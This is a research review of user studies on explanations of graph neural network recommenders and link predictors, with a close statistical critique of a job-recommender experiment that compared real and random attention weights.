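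Neither result is good reason to think a job site should replace its graph with a sentence. The preference surveys don't settle the question either, because the people who chose text over drawings in the study by Armgaan and colleagues had technical backgrounds and answered no questions about what the model had done. *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, a later paper on health apps by Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, still describes the design of explanations for lay users in critical settings as largely unexplored.

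A comparison between two displays also can't show that either is better than no explanation. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) compared text explanations, multimodal explanations and no explanation in a study of group recommendations, where a system combines several people's preferences into one choice. One rule for combining them, called least misery, tries to avoid making any member of the group very unhappy. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved objective understanding (p = .23) or people's own sense of understanding (p = .10), and the result did not depend on which rule the system used. Participants without an explanation may already have worked out a fairly simple rule for themselves, so explanations could still help with a more complicated model, such as a graph neural network. But without a similar control group, a score of 3.7 for text and 2.7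 for a graph could mean that text helped, that the graph confused people, or both.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues gave 85 healthcare practitioners AI advice about chest X-rays, with explanations that highlighted parts of the image, described the reasons in words, or did both. When the advice was wrong, the practitioners were much less accurate with text alone than with the visual explanations.

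A display can thus convey a message clearly but do little to help people reject it. If a sentence tells a recruiter that a match rests on stock control, the recruiter can probably repeat that reason later and score well on a comprehension question. But the same clarity could make a bad match more convincing. The X-ray explanations weren't graphs, but the result suggests that understanding scores shouldn't replace a test with wrong predictions.

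### Rating pieces of a citation network

The user study in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* kept the format the same and varied the quality of the explanation. The model classified papers in the Cora citation network, and each explanation was a small piece of the network around one paper. The study tested whether two properties that a computer can calculate affected how people judged the explanation.

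One property, which they call simulatability, has two parts. The piece has to be small, and the model has to give nearly the same prediction for it as for the whole graph. The researchers also ruled out loops, to avoid circular reasons such as calling Alice a database researcher because she cited Bob, who counts as one because he cited Alice. They measure the match between the predictions with

ν(G) = −[KL(y‖y′) + KL(y′‖y)],

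where y is the set of class probabilities for the whole graph, y′ is the set for the piece G, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A perfect match scores 0, and worse matches have larger negative scores.

The other property is counterfactual relevance, which measures how much the match suffers when part of the piece is removed:

μ = [ν(G) − ν(G̃)] / |Δ|.

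G̃ is what remains of the piece, and |Δ| is the size of the part removed. Dividing by |Δ| favours explanations in which removing a small part makes a big difference.

Suppose a model sorts papers into two classes, and gives one paper probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 using the whole graph, and 0.8 and 0.2 using the piece. Then ν is about −0.08, which means the two sets of probabilities are close. If removing a part of size 2 changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, ν falls to about −1.83, and the counterfactual relevance is (−0.08 + 1.83) / 2, or about 0.87. In the job example, this would be like finding that the job match depends heavily on the link to stock control.

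The researchers chose five papers and produced two explanations for each, one with high simulatability and one with low. They also made two reduced versions of each explanation, which differed in counterfactual relevance. Participants saw the whole graph, the explanation and its two reduced versions side by side, each with a bar chart of the model's class probabilities. Node colours showed the predicted class. The participants had experience searching Google Scholar, and the researchers presented the study as an evaluation of a graph-based search engine. They gave participants two practice cases but didn't mention simulatability or counterfactual relevance.

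For each case, people rated from 1 to 5 how well the explanation reproduced the original prediction, how important each removed part seemed, and how far they would accept the explanation's probabilities in place of the original ones. The researchers excluded one person who gave the same answer to every question. The remaining ten people each rated ten cases, which produced 100 ratings per question.

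People accepted explanations with high simulatability more readily (t = −6.4 for low vs. high), though they sometimes accepted those with low simulatability. They also found a removed part more convincing as a cause when its counterfactual relevance was high (p < .01). The two properties interacted strongly (p < .00001), and acceptance was highest when both were high. The researchers conclude that people first check whether an explanation reproduces the prediction and only then think about causes.

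These p-values treat the 100 ratings as if 100 people had each given one, but they came from ten people, some of whom may care a lot about simulatability and others hardly at all. Differences in how generous the raters are matter less, because everyone rated both good and bad explanations, so those differences largely cancel out. A safer analysis would subtract each person's average rating for low simulatability from their average for high, and test whether the ten differences are reliably above zero.

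The main effect might well hold up under such a test. With 50 ratings in each group, a t of 6.4 corresponds to a large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. The interaction is harder to trust, because participants saw two reduced versions of each case but gave only one acceptance rating, and the paper doesn't make clear how that rating was assigned to high or low counterfactual relevance. All the results also rest on five papers from one network.

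The bar charts create a deeper problem because participants could answer most of the questions sensibly without looking at the graph. To judge whether a piece of the graph reproduces the original prediction, or how much a removal mattered, they only had to see whether two bar charts looked alike. The ratings show that people value an explanation when they can see that it preserves the model's output, but not that the graph helped them understand why the model produced that output.

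### Scoring explanations of family ties

Automated tests of explanations usually count only one explanation as correct and don't measure how easy it is to understand. Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue (2021), in *User Scored Evaluation of Non-Unique Explanations*, tried to fix both problems with a dataset called FrenchRoyalty-200k. It contains more than 200,000 facts about French royalty from the public database DBpedia. Models must predict family relationships between people, and the dataset lists the possible explanations for each relationship.

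For example, a model might predict that Marie is Louis's grandparent. One valid explanation is that Marie is the parent of Anne and Anne is the parent of Louis. Another might be that Louis's sister is Marie's grandchild. Software that applies logical rules generated these explanations by recording which facts triggered each rule. The number of possible kinds of explanation ranged from three for a spouse to nine for a parent.

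Some rules always hold, while others need extra information, such as someone's gender, to be conclusive. The researchers applied the incomplete rules only to relationships already known to be true, so they could add partial explanations without introducing false facts into the graph.

*Evaluating Explanations of Relational Graph Convolutional Network Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs* (Halliwell, 2022) describes a study in which 42 people of 11 nationalities, with and without computer science backgrounds, rated explanations. The researchers chose family relationships because people need no special knowledge to understand them. For each type of relationship, participants saw all the possible explanations and rated how intuitive each one was. The researchers converted the average ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and rounded them to the nearest tenth.

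Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue, in *A Simplified Benchmark for Ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*, used the scores to grade two post-hoc explainers, GNNExplainer and ExplaiNE, on a graph model without attention. ExplaiNE measures how the probability of a predicted link changes when a neighbouring link becomes weaker or disappears.

The study adapted precision, which is normally the share of returned items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that are returned. The adapted measures give more credit for a correct explanation that people found intuitive than for one they found obscure. A separate measure, max-Jaccard, compares the explainer's output with every valid explanation and keeps the highest score. Each score is the number of facts the two have in common divided by the total number of distinct facts across both. If a valid explanation consists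 of two facts and the explainer returns one of them plus an irrelevant one, the score for that comparison is 1/3.

Both explainers did badly. On the full dataset, GNNExplainer had a max-Jaccard score of 0.11 and ExplaiNE 0.17. Their F1 scores, which combine the adapted precision and recall, were 0.11 and 0.18. The researchers found that both methods tended to produce explanations with the most common user score and often missed those with the highest. A more basic failure, reflected in the low max-Jaccard scores, was that most of the output didn't closely match any valid explanation.

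Both explainers scored highest on brothers and lowest on spouses. The model was also most accurate on brothers (88%) and least accurate on spouses (79%). It may have learned the rules for brothers better, which would have made those rules easier for the explainers to find. But spouses also have the fewest valid explanations, so an explainer is less likely to match one by luck. With only six relationships, it is hard to separate these possibilities.

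In his summary of the work, Halliwell asks whether a bad explanation is the explainer's fault or the result of the model failing to learn the relationship properly. The user scores can't be used to tell, because people judged explanations of why a family tie was true without seeing the model or knowing which facts it had used. Their ratings therefore measure the plausibility of the explanations rather than their faithfulness to the model.

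A follow-up study, *Impact of Injecting Ground Truth Explanations on Relational Graph Convolutional Networks*, gives some evidence that the model was partly responsible. The researchers changed the training so that the model represented each person more like the people in the corresponding correct explanation. The explainers then matched the correct explanations better, but the model's predictions got worse. A developer who wants a model to use the reasons people expect may therefore have to accept more wrong predictions.

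Plausibility can be worth measuring as long as researchers call it that. Di Mauro, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generating and Evaluating Plausible Explanations for Knowledge Graph Completion*, explicitly designed their explanations to be plausible and found that users considered them more plausible than earlier ones. *LP-DIXIT* instead measures whether an explanation helps a language model, standing in for a person, predict a link better. Its results agreed overall with users' evaluations, and the most effective explanations consisted of a single fact. Such short explanations would suit a small display, but a language model may predict the answer without relying on the explanation, as Poché and colleagues showed with text classifiers.

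### Why these results don't transfer directly to attention

None of the three graph studies showed people attention weights. In the book study, the lines in the graph represented numbers of shared readers. In the citation study, the lines connected papers in a network, and a table in that paper lists attention among the earlier explanation methods that lacked human evaluation. In the French royalty study, raters judged facts about families. In each study, people could give a good answer without knowing what the model had done, by repeating a sentence, comparing two bar charts or recognising a sensible family tie.

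Attention weights would probably be harder to understand than the lines in the book graph. A user can understand "Twelve people read both books" without knowing anything about the recommender, but an attention weight of 0.24 has no such meaning outside the model. Someone who fully understands the book graph could therefore still misread an attention display that looks identical.

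## A user experiment with real and random attention weights

In *Creating Healthy Friction*, their 2024 experiment with the job recommender, Schellingerhout and colleagues showed 30 participants both a graph model's real attention weights and random ones. This is the most direct test so far of whether the real weights help. With real weights, participants made slightly worse choices by the study's own measure and gave slightly higher ratings, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment gave people few chances to benefit from attention weights, so it doesn't prove that the weights are useless.

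EU law treats recruitment as a high-risk use of AI, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview puts CV-sorting software in that category. The rules for such software were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

### From the model to the screen

The recommender scores one candidate and one vacancy at a time. For each pair, the team extracted a small graph from the large Zhaopin graph by taking 50 random walks of up to seven steps between the two. A GATv2 layer processes this graph, then two parallel graph transformer layers score the match, one for the candidate and one for the company. A final layer combines the two scores. These graph transformers pass messages only along existing edges, so a drawing of the edges can show their weights.

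Schellingerhout and colleagues do not describe how they combined the weights from different heads and layers. Participants rarely changed the default view, which showed only the top three paths. They could switch the graph, the bar chart and ChatGPT's Dutch text on or off.

The model ranked matches only moderately well, scoring 0.606 on nDCG, a measure that rewards putting the best matches near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores above 0 because some good matches land near the top by chance. In *OKRA*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2025) later tested several methods on the Zhaopin data. A random order scored 0.449, and TF-IDF, a 1970s technique that compares the words in two documents, scored 0.605. The comparison is rough because the test lists may have differed, but the model in the experiment doesn't seem to have ranked jobs any better than simple word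 matching.

The team picked the examples by hand and discarded noticeably poor explanations. Participants therefore saw better explanations than the model usually produced and had little chance to spot a bad one.

### Thirty people, two rounds

Ten job candidates, ten recruiters and ten company representatives took part. They were aged 22 to 69, and their knowledge of AI ranged from none to a master's degree in a related field, so a few may not count as lay users. The team found them through its own contacts and Randstad. All but one took part by video call and shared their screen.

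Each participant chose from a list of five options. Candidates looked for the most interesting vacancy, company representatives for the most suitable applicant, and recruiters for the best match to a vacancy. Participants chose on behalf of an imaginary person or company instead of using their own CV or vacancy. The Zhaopin data lists skills and past jobs but has no written CVs, so the team had ChatGPT turn the lists into CVs, with added details such as company names and years of employment.

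They did this twice with the same five options, once with the real weights and once with weights that the team had randomised while keeping their total at 1. The order of the two rounds was random. Participants thought aloud, and after each round they rated the system from 1 to 10 on whether the explanation helped them understand the recommendation (transparency), whether it helped them decide (usefulness), and whether they trusted the system. The session took about half an hour.

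The team also scored each choice from 0 to 3 for correctness, based on what had happened on Zhaopin. The site records whether a candidate and a vacancy had no contact, one side looked at the other, the site presented them to each other, or they matched. The option with the best recorded outcome counted as the correct answer.

| Measure | Random weights | Real weights | p-values across the three roles |
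|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0 to 3) | 1.33 | 1.03 | .48 to 1.00 |
| Time to decide (seconds) | 366 | 330 | .48 to .85 |
| Transparency (1 to 10) | 7.12 | 7.43 | .48 to .91 |
| Usefulness (1 to 10) | 6.65 | 7.02 | .35 to .74 |
| Trust (1 to 10) | 6.36 | 6.65 | .53 to .85 |

On average, people in all three roles decided faster, gave higher ratings and chose correctly less often with real weights than with random ones. But the ratings depended much more on a person's role than on the weights. Recruiters, who match candidates to jobs for a living, trusted the system least with both kinds of weights. They rated their trust at 5.35 with random weights and 5.55 with real ones, compared with 7.02 and 7.39 for candidates.

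### The seven people who changed their choice

Only seven people chose differently in the two rounds, so they account for the whole difference in correctness. If all the scores were whole numbers, the published averages, standard deviations and test statistics leave only one possibility for what those seven did.

| Role | Number of people | Score with random weights | Score with real weights |
|---|---|---|---|
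| Candidate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Candidate | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Company representative | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Recruiter | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Five people did worse with the real weights and two did better. The other 23 made the same choice whatever the display showed.

Schellingerhout and colleagues compared the rounds with the Mann-Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as if they came from different people. A paired test suits this design better because it compares each person's scores across the two rounds. The sign test counts only how many people's scores rose and how many fell, and a split of five to two is unremarkable (p = .45). The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of each change and gives a p-value of about .06. This hints that the real weights led people to lower-scoring choices, but the result comes from only seven people.

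The unpaired test may have hidden a small benefit in the ratings. Across all 30 people, transparency ratings averaged 0.31 points higher with real weights, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A paired test would give a p-value of about .16 if people's two ratings had a correlation of 0.5, and about .03 if the correlation were 0.8, which is plausible for people who could barely tell the rounds apart. The published figures don't include the correlation, so "no significant difference" partly reflects the choice of test.

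The team also ran every test separately for each role, and with ten people per role, the tests were likely to detect only a very large difference. Even with all 30 people together, an unpaired 95% confidence interval for the effect on trust runs from about −0.6 to +1.2 points on the ten-point scale. The experiment therefore can't rule out a benefit of a full point, which would have mattered to a company choosing a display.

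### What a "correct" choice meant

The reconstructed scores also suggest that the answer key may be wrong. With real weights, nobody chose the option with the best recorded outcome. With random weights, three people did, but about six would have done so by guessing blindly. Yet the recruiters mostly agreed with each other. With random weights, nine of the ten chose an option with a score of 2, probably the same one, rather than the option with full marks.

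There are good reasons to doubt that the match scores measure how well candidates suit vacancies. A score of 0 can mean that a candidate never came into contact with a vacancy, even if the two would have suited each other. A recorded match also depended on things that participants couldn't see, such as who else applied. The employers on Zhaopin never saw the CVs that ChatGPT wrote. In *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems*, Schellingerhout acknowledges that such outcomes are not objective truths and calls the dataset "rather low-quality".

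The average scores were also close to what guessing might produce. If the five options had scores of 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, someone guessing would average 1.2, between the 1.33 for random weights and the 1.03 for real ones. When people do about as well as guessers on a measure, it is unlikely to detect whether a display helped them.

Even with a perfect answer key, the experiment would have measured only the quality of people's decisions, because participants didn't have to predict the model's output or say whether it was wrong. If the weights faithfully described a model that had ranked the wrong candidate first, a recruiter who read the display correctly and trusted it would choose that candidate and get a low score. The lower correctness with real weights is therefore compatible with those weights faithfully describing a mediocre model.

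The result is equally compatible with an unfaithful explanation. The team compared real weights with random ones but did not test whether the real weights matched what the model had used. In computer tests, GATv2's weights correlated only weakly with the effect of weakening an edge.

### Why people hardly noticed the difference

The clearest result was that participants, commenting as they worked, called work experience the model's main argument in both rounds, although it was the most important feature only in the real explanation. Company representatives and recruiters had most often chosen a candidate whose experience resembled the vacancy, and they attributed their own good reason for that choice to the model.

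Identifying this mistake doesn't depend on the doubtful answer key, because the display shows how much weight each feature had. The interviewer also asked all 30 people which features had been most and least important to the prediction. Scoring their answers against the display would have properly tested their comprehension in both rounds. The team analysed the answers for themes instead, so the paper doesn't show how many people made this mistake.

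Most participants relied on the text, where the weights were hardest to see. The real and random texts contained the same arguments because both came from the same data. They differed only in phrases such as "somewhat important" and "very important", which people tended to miss. Schellingerhout notes that a language model might accurately describe weights of 0.7 and 0.2 as "moderately high" and "fairly low" without readers noticing much of a difference. Three participants never looked at the graph or the bar chart. Those who mainly used the visual displays found it easier to see a difference and rated the real explanations as slightly more useful.

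People also took facts from the text, such as a candidate's years of experience, and weighed those facts themselves, which wasn't how the team had meant the text to be used. A text with random weights works just as well for this, because the facts in it are still true. A recruiter who reads this way can make a sensible decision without using the attention weights.

The repeated list made it even less likely that new weights would change anyone's mind. By the second round, participants had already chosen and had discussed their reasons with an interviewer. Many just looked for a large difference that might change their choice, and some said they didn't need to look at the explanations again. To get around this, the team compared only the first rounds, when nobody had seen the list before. It again found no significant difference, but it reports this comparison only for decision time, with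 ten people in each role split between real and random weights. Using a different list of similar difficulty in each round would have avoided the problem.

It is also unclear how the random displays looked. According to the paper's main text, most paths in the random condition had roughly equal weights, while the important paths in the real condition had weights above 0.9. The appendix describes an example in which the random weights varied considerably more than the real ones. Both descriptions could be accurate if the weights varied a lot between individual edges but the differences evened out along each path. Either way, the displays differed in how strongly they emphasised a few paths, as well as in whether the emphasis came from the model. If people rated the real graph as slightly more transparent, they may simply have liked having a few thick lines to follow.

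### "Healthy friction"

Schellingerhout and colleagues argue from these results that explanations should support people's decisions, since people will apply their own expertise anyway, whereas developers usually design explanations to persuade people that a recommendation is right. For the same reason, they think explanations should sometimes create "healthy friction", a disagreement that makes people stop and think.

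They base this partly on the reasons people gave for changing their choice. A participant with the random weights (P23) was satisfied because "a little more emphasis is placed on his qualifications in accounting and finance". The team suggests that no path in the random display stood out, so people could find support in it for whatever they already believed. The real weights were more decisive and could push people towards a particular option. Another participant (P14) explained such a choice by pointing to the graph: "because those lines are thicker, they reflect the pattern much more".

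P14 illustrates the trouble with this kind of friction. P14 paid close attention to the display and took the thick lines to mean that the connection was much stronger with one candidate, whom the answer key counted as wrong. But an attention weight doesn't indicate whether a connection counts for or against a candidate, so a thick line could equally have represented a reason against that one.

The team thinks the missing sign confused others too. Participants wondered why something they considered irrelevant had a high weight, and didn't realise that it might be a strong argument against the match. Some wrongly assumed that the five options were the model's top five, which would have made every argument look like one in favour. This explanation is plausible, but no participant explicitly mentioned the missing sign, and the experiment didn't test a display with signed weights. An irrelevant-looking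 feature might also have had a high weight because the model was poor, or because attention didn't reflect what the model had used.

It is harder to say whether the friction was healthy. Healthy friction should have led people to better decisions when the display disagreed with them, but by the study's measure, five of the seven who changed their choice did worse with the real weights. The answer key is too weak to show whether the friction helped or harmed. The random weights also contained no deliberate counterarguments. A fair test would compare an explanation that challenges the user's choice with one that supports it, and count how often each leads to a better decision.

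Participants wanted explanations to refer directly to the CV and the vacancy, for instance by stating that the job requires two years of experience and that the candidate has them. Information from the dataset that didn't appear in the CV confused them, as did arguments based on other people, such as a candidate with similar skills who had once held the job. Many considered these arguments weak or nonsensical. Participants also found three paths too few to trust, since the system might have ignored something important. They described the explanations as a "push in the right direction" that they would still have to verify.

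Participants' preferences were broadly the same as in the 2023 interviews, though company representatives were now divided about the graph. Overlapping edges made it hard to read, and some needed the text to understand it. Only a few people used the bar chart.

### How long people look at an explanation

If people ignore explanations in general, the job experiment may provide little evidence about attention weights in particular. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found that people often spent only a few seconds on an explanation. Their 283 online participants each judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Depending on the group, the suggestion came with no explanation, coloured highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or a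 text. All three kinds of explanation showed how important each feature was, but none used attention weights.

In 44.8% of cases, participants made their final choice within five seconds of seeing the suggestion. This figure appears to include the group that was given no explanation, so it may overstate how often people skipped an explanation. People took about four times as long with the text as with no explanation, and about three times as long with the bar chart. Spillner and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the time needed to read the text or find something in the chart.

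One explanation also contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. But it came with the easiest student in the set, and the AI agreed with the first choice of everyone who saw it, so they had no particular reason to read on. Across all the cases, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

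This supports one part of the friction idea, since disagreement does make people look for longer, but they don't necessarily judge the advice well. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. When people with no experience of AI saw the text, it persuaded most of them to switch, whether the AI was right (77%) or wrong (73%). Their d′ was about 0.1, which means they could barely distinguish good advice from bad.

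Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's suggestions. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so people would have done at least as well by accepting every suggestion.

Participants in the job experiment spent five to six minutes on each round, and nearly all were on a video call with a researcher. They read a lot, especially the text, but the weights still made little difference to their choices. A recruiter working through a long list alone would probably look at the weights even less. The experiment didn't record whether participants agreed with the model before they saw its explanation, so it can't show whether those who disagreed examined the weights more closely.

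### OKRA, the next version of the recommender

The team's newer model, OKRA, addresses two of the weaknesses in the experiment. It ranks jobs much better, with an nDCG of 0.853 on the Zhaopin data and 0.769 on private data from a recruitment agency, where a random order scored 0.195. It is also meant to separate reasons for a match from reasons against it.

OKRA adopts MEGAN's separate channels for and against a prediction. It uses four, so the candidate's side and the company's side of the match each get a positive and a negative explanation. In the warehouse example, "stock control" could appear as a reason to hire the candidate and "transport" as a reason not to.

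It isn't clear that the channels work this way. Schellingerhout and colleagues describe training OKRA to rank matches correctly, but mention nothing like the co-training that gave MEGAN's channels their direction. Without it, the "negative" channel need not contain reasons against a match. A developer could check with the switch-off test that Teufel and colleagues ran on MEGAN. The OKRA paper evaluates the model's accuracy and its fairness to rural applicants and employers, but doesn't test its explanations.

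How OKRA combines the two sides also makes its explanations harder to present. It computes one score for the candidate and another for the company, then takes their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of two positive scores. If a job scores 80 for the candidate and 20 for the company, the result is 32, while an ordinary average would be 50. A candidate who saw only their own side of the explanation would see many good reasons for the match but not why it ranked so low.

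No job seekers, recruiters or employers had evaluated OKRA's explanations when the paper appeared. The team planned a large user study, and Schellingerhout had already outlined a live version in which people would submit their own CV or vacancy. Participants would not need to role-play and could work independently, which would make larger samples easier to collect. Schellingerhout discussed the research in February 2026 in the Data Skeptic podcast episode *Healthy Friction in Job Recommender Systems*. The episode's description covers the experiment with real and random explanations but mentions no user study of OKRA.
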